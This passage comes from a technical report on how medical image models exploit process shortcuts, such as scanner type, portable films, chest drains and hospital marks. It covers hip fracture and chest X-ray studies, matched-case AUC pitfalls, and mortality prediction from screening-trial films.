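The fall to 0.67 doesn't isolate the contribution of the patient's body, because some patient variables also reflect the care process. The pain and fall variables come from the reason the doctor typed for the X-ray. Fracture patients were *less* likely to have pain on record, which makes little medical sense unless doctors wrote only "fall" for many of them. The researchers also estimated missing body mass index values partly from process variables. Matching on symptoms evened out the odds of fracture between the two busiest scanners, which suggests that hospitals send patients to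 different machines depending on their complaint.

Results on a matched set also don't show how well a model would perform in a clinic, because half of the set's films show a fracture. In the random-control set, 76% of the films the model flagged had a fracture. In the full test data, where fractures are rare, only 9% did, although the AUC was almost the same. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, a study of samples drawn from a Dutch cohort of 4,377 people, describes the usual remedy, which is to weight the sampled patients so that they represent the whole population.

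### A fracture model that kept its score

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a second fracture model, which Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had trained on films from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017) reported an AUC of 0.994 for this model. In Badgeley and colleagues' test, its AUC was 0.99 both with random controls and with controls matched on everything available.

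The Adelaide team had built their model differently. A small network first located the top of the thigh bone and cut out a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, keeping the original resolution and discarding the edges of the film, where hospital marks tend to be. The main network then trained only on these squares, with no earlier training on everyday photographs. By a later count, its training set had nearly 5,000 examples of a fracture, compared with 572 at Mount Sinai. The labels were also better, because the team combined radiology reports with surgical records and a radiologist reviewed every image in the test set.

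The comparison is limited because Adelaide had fewer variables to match on. Its records did not include the scanner model, the variable that was easiest to detect in the New York films, so the matching could not balance it (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*).

The Adelaide model still seems unlikely to have relied on the scanner. Its test images all came from the emergency department, which removes differences between departments. In New York, the full list of process variables reached an AUC of only 0.89, and process signals would have to be far more informative in Adelaide to reach 0.99. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested the model on 81 hip films taken by different staff at Stanford in California, and its AUC was 0.980.

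The model's errors also suggest that it uses the bone, because it did worse on films where the bone looked unusual. In a set of 400 Adelaide films, it was wrong on 2.5% overall but on three of the six with abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, which deforms bone. Six films are too few to estimate an error rate.

At the cutoff the team had chosen in Adelaide, the model caught 95.5% of fractures there but only 75% at Stanford, a drop that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say would make it clinically unusable. To get back above 95%, they had to lower the cutoff from 0.62 to 0.0001. The model still ranked the films correctly, but its scores had shifted. AUC can't detect this kind of shift, even on a matched test set, because it depends only on the ranking.

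### What the drop to 0.52 can prove

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that their model predicted fracture indirectly, through patient and process variables, and did not detect the fracture itself. The evidence for this conclusion is good for their own model but much weaker for image models in general.

The method was almost bound to pick up the scanner. Its ten components keep the largest differences between films, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. A hairline fracture is a small difference, so much of it may have been in the 32% of variation that the researchers discarded. Shrinking the films made fractures even harder to detect. The Adelaide films were over 3,000 pixels on each side, and reducing a film of that size to 299 merges about 100 pixels into one. The researchers simplified the method to compare many models quickly, and they list these simplifications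 as limitations. The experiment therefore shows what a model relies on when scanner differences are easy to see but fractures are not. The Adelaide model suggests that better images and more fracture examples remove much of this reliance on the scanner.

The matched set was also small, with 411 films from only 186 patients. The interval of 0.46 to 0.58 was calculated as if the films were independent, but many patients contributed more than one, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

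A less obvious problem is that the researchers calculated a single AUC for the whole matched set, which compares every fracture film with every control, not only with its own match. Pearce (2016), in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, which the fracture paper cites, warns that matching alone does not control for the matching factors and that the analysis may still have to adjust for them. Janes and Pepe, in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, call that adjustment essential for measuring accuracy. According to the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, ignoring individual matching in the analysis usually biases the results towards finding no effect.

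An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the matched patients fall into ten equal groups by age, scanner and priority. A model's score depends mostly on the group, but within each group every fracture film scores slightly higher than every control. The AUC within each group is then 1.0. In the pooled set, a fracture film beats a control from its own group or a lower one and loses to a control from a higher one. For *k* groups, the pooled AUC is:

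AUC = (k + 1) / 2k

For ten groups, that is 0.55, which is inside the New York model's interval. That model can't have been nearly so good within groups, because the joint model with all the variables would then have been close to perfect. But a modest ability to detect fractures could have been hidden this way, and an AUC calculated within matched groups would have shown it.

**Overmatching** is the other way to lose a real signal. It means matching on something so closely tied to what the model measures that cases and controls no longer differ on it. Suppose 80% of fracture patients and 20% of other patients have swelling that shows on the X-ray, and doctors mark an order as a priority whenever they see swelling. A model that detects only swelling has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.80. If the researchers match on priority, 80% of the controls also have swelling, and the AUC falls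 to 0.5. The model still detects a real sign of fracture, but matching has removed its advantage because doctors used the same sign to set priority.

Matching on age also removes a physiological signal, because old bones look thin on an X-ray and thin bones break more easily. Dropping the matching would not fix this. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* explains that when a matching factor is related to both the measurement and the disease, matching biases the result towards no association, but choosing controls at random biases it even more in the opposite direction.

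Overmatching can't fully explain the AUC of 0.52. If a model detects the break itself, matching on swelling or age barely lowers its AUC, because the controls have no break. A model that flags a visible break in 60% of fracture patients and 5% of others has an AUC of about 0.78 with or without the matching, provided that visible breaks are equally common with and without swelling. So the 0.52 suggests that the New York score contained little information about the break itself, but it doesn't show that the rest of the score came from process signals.

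The New York images may still have held useful information. Adding the image to a model that already had patient and process variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.14 to 0.40. If the ten numbers representing each image contained only what was in the records, the gain should have been close to zero. The joint model may have found signs of fracture that the image-only model had weighted badly, or it may have picked up process details missing from the records, which did not give the department for about a third of the films.

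### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiologist who gets a score from an image model already knows the patient's age, symptoms and how urgent the request was. If the score partly reflects the same facts, the radiologist may count them twice. Suppose a radiologist judges that an 80-year-old who has fallen has a 30% chance of a hip fracture, or odds of 3 to 7. The model gives a score that is four times as common in patients with a fracture as in patients without one. If the radiologist treats the score as new evidence, the odds rise to 12 to 7, or 63%. But if the model derived its score entirely from signs of age and urgency that the radiologist had already considered, the correct estimate is still 30%.

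Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a naive Bayes model, which combines pieces of evidence as if each were independent of the others. It combined the image model's score with the patient and process variables, as a clinician unaware of the overlap might. They compared it with a joint model that learned from the image and the variables together, so it could account for the overlap. The joint model had an AUC of 0.91 and the naive Bayes model 0.90. Without the process variables, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.84, respectively.

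The loss is small, though statistically significant, and it may not be entirely due to the image. Naive Bayes also treats the clinical variables as independent of one another, so it counts the scanner's model and manufacturer as two separate pieces of evidence. But AUC is a poor measure of the harm. If the doctor's estimate doubled for every high-risk patient, as it did in the example above, the ranking would barely change, but far more patients would have unnecessary scans.

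The study also had no human readers, and the naive Bayes model is only a rough stand-in for a doctor. A doctor might discount a score that seems to repeat the obvious, or might trust it too much.

Whether the overlap matters depends on how a hospital uses the model. Badgeley and colleagues point out that a program working entirely on its own, as some have proposed for eye screening, benefits from using patient and process information even if no one knows it does so. When a doctor will combine the score with other facts, they suggest a joint model that reports separately how much of the risk comes from the image and how much from the patient's details. The doctor could then correct the part that doesn't fit the patient, for example if the model adds risk for menopause but the woman takes hormone therapy.

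The matched AUC shows how well the score works among patients who look alike on paper, but it doesn't directly measure what the image adds for such a doctor. Janes and Pepe found that matching greatly complicates any estimate of what a marker adds to the matching variables. A more direct way is to compare a model with and without the image on unmatched patients, as the New York team also did.

### Balanced and inverted tests since 2025

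Recent studies use a simpler form of matching, usually with one known shortcut at a time. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests each model on the dataset's standard test set and two other versions of it. The balanced version has no link between the diagnosis and the confounding variable. The inverted version reverses the link found in the training data, so that 95% of its cases are combinations that were rare in training. A model that has avoided the shortcut should score about the same on all three.

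The inverted set is a useful addition to the New York design. The model from the invented hospital, which predicted death only from whether the film was portable, has an AUC of 0.5 on a balanced set. Its AUC is 0.05 on an inverted set where 95% of the patients who died had upright films and 95% of the survivors had portable ones. Partial reliance on a shortcut is easier to see on an inverted set because using the shortcut lowers the AUC there, whereas on a balanced set it only stops helping.

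*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds artificial shortcuts to medical images, so the researchers know in advance what the model could exploit. When a noise pattern always matched the label during training, an ordinarily trained network learned only the noise, scoring 1.00 on test images where the pattern agreed with the label and 0.00 where it didn't. A network trained on images without the pattern scored 0.86 on the conflicting images. This is a worst case, because real process signals are rarely tied this closely to the diagnosis.

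*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study of pneumonia diagnosis in children, warns that a model can rank patients as well on new data as it did before and still make poor decisions, because the cutoff and the meaning of the scores do not carry over. This happened to the Adelaide model at Stanford. A balanced test therefore needs to check the cutoff as well as the AUC.

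Tests on matched patients are easiest when there is one shortcut and someone has recorded it. Matching on many variables at once leaves fewer suitable controls. The New York set with random controls included films from ten scanners, and the fully matched set had films from only six. Matching also requires records of the variables, and Badgeley and colleagues noted in 2019 that the largest public collections of medical X-rays had no information about scanner settings or the hospital process. Researchers who relied on those collections could not have run this test.

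## Chest X-rays in hospital: portable films, tubes and hospital marks

A chest film shows some process signals directly, even when nobody has recorded the scanner or the ward. A trained reader can see that the patient was lying in bed, that a tube runs down the windpipe or that a technician put a letter in the corner. Researchers can label these features by eye and check how a network behaves with and without them.

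### What a portable film looks like

For an ordinary chest X-ray, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back. For a portable film, the patient lies or sits in bed with the detector behind them, and the beam enters from the front. The heart is near the front of the chest, so on a portable film it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow:

magnification = (distance from source to detector) / (distance from source to heart)

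For a standing patient, the X-ray source might be 180 cm from the detector and the heart 8 cm from it, so the shadow is 180/172, or 1.05 times the heart's true width. At the bedside, the source may be only 100 cm away and the heart 16 cm from the detector, which gives 100/84, or 1.19. The same heart therefore looks about 14% wider than it does on the standing film. Patients also can't breathe in as deeply when they are lying down, so their lungs look smaller and hazier. A wide heart shadow may be due to an enlarged heart, or only to the way the film was taken because the patient was too ill to stand.

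*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that at Mount Sinai, also the source of the hip films, 80% of the chest films with a recorded film type were portable. Radiologists mentioned pneumonia in their reports on 41.1% of the portable films from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The rate for all Mount Sinai films was 34.2%, so the rate for the rest must have been about 17%, if these percentages cover the whole collection.

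Many films also have text burned into the image. Portable films from Mount Sinai's emergency department had distinctive text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. The hospital also stored them with the colours inverted, so that air looked white.

Tubes, lines and drains, which radiologists call support devices, show what treatment the patient was having. A breathing tube means a ventilator is breathing for the patient. A chest drain lets out air or fluid from around the lung, and a pacemaker usually means long-standing heart disease. Each device reflects both the patient's condition and a doctor's decision to treat it. Very ill patients also have more films taken. *PCXR-Copilot* (2026), which describes software for children's chest X-rays, notes that children in intensive care often have one every day, partly to check the position of their devices.

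### A network that could name the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on 158,323 films from three American hospital systems to detect pneumonia, which is a diagnosis rather than an outcome. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of 42,396 films) than at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center (1.2% of 112,120) or in the Indiana University network (1.0% of 3,807). This was partly because Mount Sinai's films came mostly from inpatients and Indiana's only from outpatients, and partly because Mount Sinai's films were labelled positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

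A separate network, trained to identify which hospital system a film came from, was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test films, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient portable films from its emergency department portable films with no errors on 6,254 test films. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The researchers noticed the inverted colours and the text only when they looked through the images afterwards.

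One strong clue to the hospital was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. The researchers divided the network's view of each film into 49 squares, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. This probably overstates how widely the clues are spread, because each square in the network's last layer also draws on the image around it.

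The pneumonia results show what this ability can do to an AUC:

| Network trained on | Mount Sinai test films | NIH test films | Both together | Indiana test films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| No image, only the hospital's pneumonia rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | not tested |

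The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test films, but within each hospital it did no better than a network trained there alone. Its gain on the pooled films came from ranking films from one hospital against films from the other. About 91% of the pneumonia films in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other films. A process-only baseline that uses only the hospital's name, and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, therefore has an AUC of about 0.5 + (0.91 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86.

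The paper emphasises the pooled network's fall from 0.931 on the training hospitals to 0.815 at Indiana, but 0.815 was the highest score any of the three networks reached there. The table therefore shows that pooling inflated the score on the training hospitals, not that it made the network worse elsewhere. The uncertainty is wide, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films.

Better evidence of harm comes from an experiment that varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between hospitals. The researchers drew sets of 10,000 Mount Sinai and 10,000 NIH patients, always with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on their films but only 0.641 at Indiana. Making NIH the hospital with more pneumonia had a similar effect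 (0.849 and 0.683). When the hospital was a more useful clue, the network relied on it more and learned less that worked elsewhere.

A hospital's metal token gives a model no useful information in another city, but portable films indicate sicker patients almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on features like portable films may perform well at new hospitals and still have little clinical value.

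### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain and then take more films to check on it, so many films labelled "collapsed lung" show patients who are already being treated.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports on a network trained on the NIH films. A radiologist on the team reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then labelled every collapsed-lung film in the test set by whether it showed a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall.

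Patients without a drain most need a detector, since a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. Most emergency department patients with a new collapse have no drain yet, so the expected figure there is closer to 0.77 than to 0.87.

The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers compared both groups with the same films of patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 can't be attributed entirely to the drain, because lungs without a drain may have had smaller collapses that are harder to see.

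*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines a network trained to match medical images with text. Among NIH films without a collapsed lung, the network gave higher confidence scores for collapse to those with a drain. A difference in the size of the collapse can't explain this, because none of these lungs had collapsed. But the effect was fairly small. Films without a collapsed lung scored below 0.25 even with a drain, while films with a collapsed lung scored 0.35 to 0.41.

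Drains can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks detected collapsed lungs less well in one sex than the other, and that drains were more common in one sex. The difference in accuracy was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the data for drains.

General-purpose models that handle both text and images show a similar pattern. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested such a model on separating normal from abnormal chest films. One of the concepts the model relied on most was "wiring", which was strongest on films with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. This is weaker evidence than the drain studies, because the task was very broad and a patient with a pacemaker does have something wrong.

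Researchers can sometimes find such a subgroup without a radiologist spotting the pattern first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the collapsed-lung films by the network's internal description of each image. Drains appeared in 17% of films in the high-error cluster and 84% of films in the low-error cluster. The method worked less well on a collection of bone X-rays, where the share of films showing metal hardware barely differed between clusters.

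### Predicting death and deterioration

The studies described so far concern diagnosis. A hospital model that predicts death could use the same features, and they should improve its predictions, since patients with breathing tubes die more often than those without. Few studies that predict death or deterioration from chest films have held these features constant.

| Study | What it predicts | Film type | Devices | Hospital |
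|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilated COVID-19 patients (2022) | Death in hospital | All portable | All on a ventilator, other devices not examined | One hospital |
| Ward patients (2025) | Move to intensive care, or death on the ward, within 24 hours | Mixed, no adjustment in the main text | No adjustment in the main text | One health system |
| Pneumonia patients (2026) | Nothing, it describes films of patients who died and survived | Not matched | Not matched | One hospital |

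The first study, *Deep learning of longitudinal chest X-ray and clinical variables* (Duanmu, Ren and colleagues, 2022), comes closest to a controlled test. It followed 186 COVID-19 patients through their first five days on a ventilator, and 76 of them died. A network using the portable films from all five days predicted death with an AUC of 0.80. A model using vital signs, blood tests, age and existing illnesses scored 0.83, and one using both kinds of data scored 0.87, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

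Neither film type nor the presence of a ventilator could have produced the AUC of 0.80, because every patient had the same type of film and was on a ventilator. The films must hold other information about who will die. It may come from the lungs, but it could also come from drains, extra lines or signs of age, since the patients who died were older (median 67 against 56). The researchers didn't check for other devices or mask anything outside the lungs. With one film from the first day, the AUC was only 0.67. The improvement over five days could reflect worsening lungs or the equipment that staff added as patients got worse.

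The study is also small, with about 15 deaths in each fifth of the data that the researchers held back for testing. They excluded patients with less than five days of data, so the results don't cover patients who died or recovered quickly.

Rahman, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches Using Chest Radiographs for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, studied ward patients at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals who already had a high score on eCART, an early warning system based on vital signs and blood tests. They used each patient's latest chest film from the 48 hours before the high score. Of 21,817 admissions, 7.6% ended in a move to intensive care or death on the ward within a day. The best network had an AUC of 0.734.

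This study mixed films taken with the beam from the front and from the back, so a network could gain by telling them apart. The main text reports no separate results by film type and no check on devices. The outcome also depends on staff, who decide whether to move a patient to intensive care. Only about a quarter of the patients with a high eCART score had a recent film, and a doctor who orders one may already be worried. Having a film can't help the network rank patients within the study, since they all had one, but the result is limited to patients whose doctors had ordered one. The 0.734 is probably slightly optimistic, because it is the best result from 60 combinations of network and image processing.

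*Deep Learning Models to Predict Fatal Pneumonia Using Chest X-Ray Images* reports good accuracy in distinguishing fatal from non-fatal cases using films taken at diagnosis. All the patients came from one Japanese hospital, which removes differences between hospitals but not between film types, because patients who can't stand will still have portable films.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for visible differences between the films of pneumonia patients who died in hospital and the films of those who survived for at least a year or were still alive. They matched the two groups on age and sex. Their system shows small samples from each group to a language model, which describes possible differences. A second model then scores how well each description fits all the films in one group compared with the other.

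The patients who died had more tubes and lines, and also more widespread lung shadowing, more fluid around the lungs and smaller lung volumes. For deaths within 30 or 90 days instead, the differences in devices shrank and the lung findings became more prominent. This makes sense if devices mostly show how ill a patient is at that moment. If this pattern holds more generally, devices should matter most to models that predict death during the same hospital stay.

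This is the most direct evidence on mortality, but it doesn't show which features predict better, because the system produces descriptions rather than predictions. On a benchmark with known answers, its top description was right 47% of the time, though radiologists who reviewed these findings thought them clinically reasonable. The groups were also not matched on film type, so some of the larger heart shadows and smaller lungs among the patients who died may come from taking more of their films in bed.

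No study found for this report shows that film type, devices and hospital marks predict death better than the appearance of the lungs does. The evidence that networks rely on these features comes from diagnosis. Extending it to mortality is an inference, though a reasonable one, because the features are easy to detect and clearly linked to severe illness. But their link to death could be weaker than the link between a drain and a collapsed lung, because a drain is the treatment for that condition.

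### Scoring within one film type

The simplest test is to calculate the AUC separately for portable and standing films. In the invented hospital, this lowered the "portable" model's AUC from 0.75 to 0.5. The test needs no retraining, but someone must label the films if their type wasn't recorded. The COVID-19 study in effect did this by including only portable films.

Restricting the film type doesn't remove other process signals. Mount Sinai's inpatient and emergency films were all portable, and a network still separated the two groups perfectly. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, used only films taken with the beam entering from the back, from four large public collections, and their network still identified the source collection with near-perfect accuracy. A developer who pools films from several hospitals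 therefore has to score the model within each hospital as well.

### Masking the lungs

Another test is to cover part of the image. If a network still detects lung disease when the lungs are blacked out, it must be using something else. In *Mask of truth* (2024), networks trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest films, scored above chance under every form of masking tested. Networks trained on full images did better on films with the relevant region removed than on films showing only that region.

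This result doesn't prove that the networks used tubes or text. A black shape in place of the lungs still reveals their size and outline, and some diseases leave signs outside the lungs. A network trained on full images may also do badly on the lungs alone because its training included no such images.

Training on masked images avoids this last problem. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compares networks trained to predict diagnoses from full films with networks trained on films cropped to the lungs, with a narrow or a wide margin. Full images gave the best average AUC, 0.794. Masking may have lowered performance by removing shortcuts or by removing useful anatomy such as the heart's border.

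Masking also works poorly for chest drains. A drain usually lies inside the lung outline, so cropping to the lungs keeps it in the image, and blacking out the lungs removes it along with the disease. Masking works better for text and tokens in the corners of the image.

### Adding and removing features

Image editing avoids this overlap by changing one feature of a film and leaving the rest the same, so any change in the model's score comes from the edit. To test whether a model relies on drains, a researcher would add a drain to a film of healthy lungs and see whether the score for collapsed lung rises, then remove the drain from a film of a collapsed lung and see whether the score falls. For a model that predicts death, the equivalent would be to add or remove a breathing tube.

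In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool that edits chest films from a written instruction, adding signs of disease but not devices. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited films realistic, and six of the eight requested diseases appeared in 89% to 99% of the films meant to show them. The researchers then added one disease at a time to normal films and ran four existing diagnostic models on the edited films.

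Adding one disease changed the models' scores for all the others. In one model, adding an unrelated disease raised the score for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentiles. Another model was less affected overall, but a lung mass still raised its scores for everything else. The models seem to respond partly to signs of general illness, which would help them predict death but make it harder for them to tell diseases apart.

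Some of the effect may come from the editing tool. For most of the other diseases, 35% to 50% of the edited films also showed an unintended enlarged heart, as did 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. A model may therefore have been correct when its score for an enlarged heart rose after such an edit. The readers also saw no real films for comparison, and an edit may leave traces that a network detects and a person doesn't.

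Training on a mixture of real and edited films reduced the effect. AUCs were higher than those of a network trained only on real films from the same collection, by 3% to 19% on two collections and by 1% to 11% for five of six diseases on outside data. The retrained network erred slightly in the opposite direction, underestimating a disease when another was present, because each edited film had only one added disease.

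None of these results involve a device. *PCXR-Copilot* describes software that locates devices on children's films and suppresses them so that fluid in the lungs is easier to judge. Running a mortality model on the same films with and without the devices suppressed would directly test whether the model relies on them, provided that the software doesn't also blur the lung behind the tube.

### Predicting from film type and devices alone

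A process-only baseline for a mortality model would use film type, department and a list of visible devices, but nothing else from the image. Radiologists could label the devices, or a detection network could do it for a large collection.

The nearest published example is for a diagnosis, pneumonia, which the hospital's name alone predicted with an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled films. The Mount Sinai figures allow a rough estimate for film type. Portable films with a recorded department made up about 87% of the pneumonia films there and 66% of the others. That difference alone gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.87 − 0.66) / 2, or about 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the network trained on the images, so within one hospital film type explains only a small part of the network's ability to detect pneumonia. The AUC for death could be higher, because film type reflects how ill a patient is more directly than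 it reflects pneumonia.

A list of devices could predict death well even in a hospital where lung damage caused every death. So, as with the hospital charges, a high baseline would not show that patients' physical condition hardly matters. It would be more informative if an image model predicted death much better than the list among patients with the same devices.

*Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) used live hospital data to test whether adding chest films to continuously monitored records improves predictions of respiratory failure. The films improved some measures of accuracy but not all. The doctors in the study raised few false alarms but missed many of the patients who went on to deteriorate. An improvement over the record is more convincing than a high AUC from films alone, because the record already includes much of what staff have done. But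 a record may not list every line and drain, so the improvement could still come partly from the devices visible on the films.

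## Chest X-rays in screening trials: predicting death when everyone is filmed alike

A hospital chest X-ray comes with information about the ward, the film type and the doctor's reason for ordering it. Films from a screening trial lack most of this information because volunteers who feel well have X-rays on the trial's schedule. In *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs*, Lu, Ivanov and colleagues (2019) used such films to train CXR-Risk, a network that uses a single chest X-ray to estimate a person's chance of dying from any cause over about 12 years.

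### One trial for training, two for testing

The training films came from the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) Cancer Screening Trial. Between 1993 and 2001 it enrolled people aged 55 to 74 at ten American centres and randomly assigned them to yearly chest X-rays or to none. Lu and colleagues had first films for 52,320 people in the X-ray group. They developed the network on a random four-fifths of these people, using 85,748 films from the first two rounds of screening, and kept the other 10,464 for testing. The network received only the image, without the person's age, sex or smoking history.

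They also tested it on 5,493 people from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), which enrolled heavy smokers of the same ages at 21 centres from 2002 to 2004. Median follow-up was 12.2 years in PLCO and 6.3 years in NLST.

To report the results, the researchers divided the scores into five risk groups, using cutoffs set on the development films. The lowest 25% of scores counted as very low risk, the next 25% as low, the next 25% as moderate, the next 20% as high and the top 5% as very high.

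| Risk group | Died, PLCO | Adjusted hazard ratio, PLCO | Died, NLST | Adjusted hazard ratio, NLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 3.8% | 1 (reference) | 2.7% | 1 (reference) |
| Low | 7.8% | 1.4 | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Moderate | 12.7% | 1.7 | 6.7% | 1.7 |
| High | 24.9% | 2.6 | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| Very high | 53.0% | 4.8 (3.6–6.4) | 33.9% | 7.0 (4.0–12.1) |

The adjustment covers ten risk factors, including age, sex, smoking, diabetes and previous heart attack, and nine findings radiologists had recorded, such as a lung nodule or an enlarged heart. Without the adjustment, the hazard ratios for the very high group were 18.3 and 15.2, so much of the score's predictive power overlaps with facts a short questionnaire would collect. Heat maps of the network's activity often highlighted the heart and the aorta, but also the outline of the breasts and chest wall, which Lu and colleagues say convey age,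 sex and build. These are facts about the patient's body rather than their care, even if a doctor already knows them.

The AUC was 0.75 in PLCO and 0.68 in NLST, which is modest compared with the hazard ratios. The very-high-risk group was small, and more than four-fifths of the deaths in each trial happened outside it.

### What the protocol removes

*Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches Using Chest Radiographs for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* notes that hospital staff often take chest films because a patient is getting worse. In the two trials, chance decided who had X-rays and the protocol decided when. Having a film therefore gave no information about a person's health within the X-ray group, since everyone in it was due to have one. (This is close to the exception in Shahin and colleagues' proof, where staff test everybody.)

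The participants also stood for the film, with the beam entering from the back, so a network could not improve its predictions by detecting portable films. They had no symptoms when they enrolled, and few if any would have had a breathing tube or chest drain. The "portable" model from the invented hospital would have an AUC of 0.5 on these films.

Death also depends less on staff decisions than readmission or transfer to intensive care does. The trials checked deaths against the National Death Index, a federal register. Lu and colleagues calculated the scores years after the X-rays were taken, so no doctor could have treated anyone differently because of a score.

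### Centres, dates and old operations

The films still differed despite the protocol. The PLCO test participants came from the same ten centres as the training participants, and the analysis did not adjust for centre. Zech and colleagues' networks could identify a film's hospital almost perfectly, so CXR-Risk could presumably have learned which centres had more deaths.

Recognising the centre where a film was taken could explain only a small part of the score's accuracy. Suppose that 10% of participants died at half of the centres and 17% at the other half, a larger gap than one would expect among volunteers who met the same entry criteria. A model that knew only the centre would then have an AUC of about 0.57. The score also predicted death in NLST, a later trial with different sites, where a rule about PLCO's centres would be of little use. Its lower AUC there is not good evidence that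 the model lost a shortcut, because everyone in NLST was a heavy smoker and the follow-up was half as long.

The date of the film is a less obvious clue, and a weak one. PLCO followed people for up to 13 years or until the end of 2009, so someone who joined in the summer of 2001 was followed for only about eight and a half years. The network's training did not adjust for this difference. If changes in equipment made the older films recognisable, the network could have learned to associate them with more deaths. At PLCO's average death rate, about 10% of people would die in eight and a half years and 14% in 13 years. Even if half of the participants had been followed for eight and a half years and half for 13, the date alone would give an AUC of only about 0.56.

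The causes of death are also consistent with the model detecting something in the body. After adjustment, people in PLCO's very high-risk group were 27.5 times as likely to die of respiratory illness as those in the very low-risk group, 11.1 times as likely to die of lung cancer and 3.6 times as likely to die of cardiovascular illness. The confidence intervals are wide, but it is not obvious why clues about the centre or the date would be so much more strongly associated with deaths from lung disease.

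Lu and colleagues also checked whether the way a technician took the film affected the score. For 573 PLCO participants, staff had repeated a film, usually because the first had cut off part of the lung or was overexposed. The scores for the two films agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). Both films came from the same centre, so this can't rule out an effect of the centre or its equipment.

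Traces of past treatment are harder to classify. One film in the paper, of a man in his sixties, shows the wires surgeons use to close the breastbone after chest surgery. The network rated him as very high risk, and he died of cardiovascular illness seven years later. A pacemaker would be just as visible. Like a drain, wires and pacemakers reflect a decision about care as well as a disease, but they usually stay in the body for years, so they are much weaker evidence of how ill someone was on the day of the film.

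One way to decide whether a mark on an X-ray reflects disease or care is to ask whether the patient would still have it if another hospital had treated them. Often they would not, since some patients with blocked heart arteries have surgery, which leaves wires in the chest, and others have stents or drugs. A network that relied on wires would underestimate the risk of patients from hospitals that operate less. It seems reasonable to count wires and pacemakers as disease history when comparing a network with radiologists, who can see them too. They should count as process when the claim is that a network detects unnoticed illness, because a doctor had already found the illness and operated.

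Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis for people who had never had a heart attack, stroke or cancer, which would remove many of those with surgical wires or clips. The adjusted hazard ratio for the very high group stayed at 4.8 in PLCO and fell from 7.0 to 4.8 in NLST, though the NLST confidence intervals overlap widely. This is only a partial check for treatment traces, because the analysis would still include someone with a pacemaker or a bypass operation but no heart attack.

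### Radiologists' findings and radiologists' forecasts

Adding CXR-Risk to the radiologists' findings raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.74 in PLCO and from 0.59 to 0.70 in NLST. The radiologists' task was to report potentially significant abnormalities, not to predict death, so this isn't a clear win over them. The analysis also used nine of these abnormalities as yes-or-no variables. It therefore treated a slightly enlarged heart the same as a very enlarged one, and treated a frail person's film as clear if it had no reportable abnormality.

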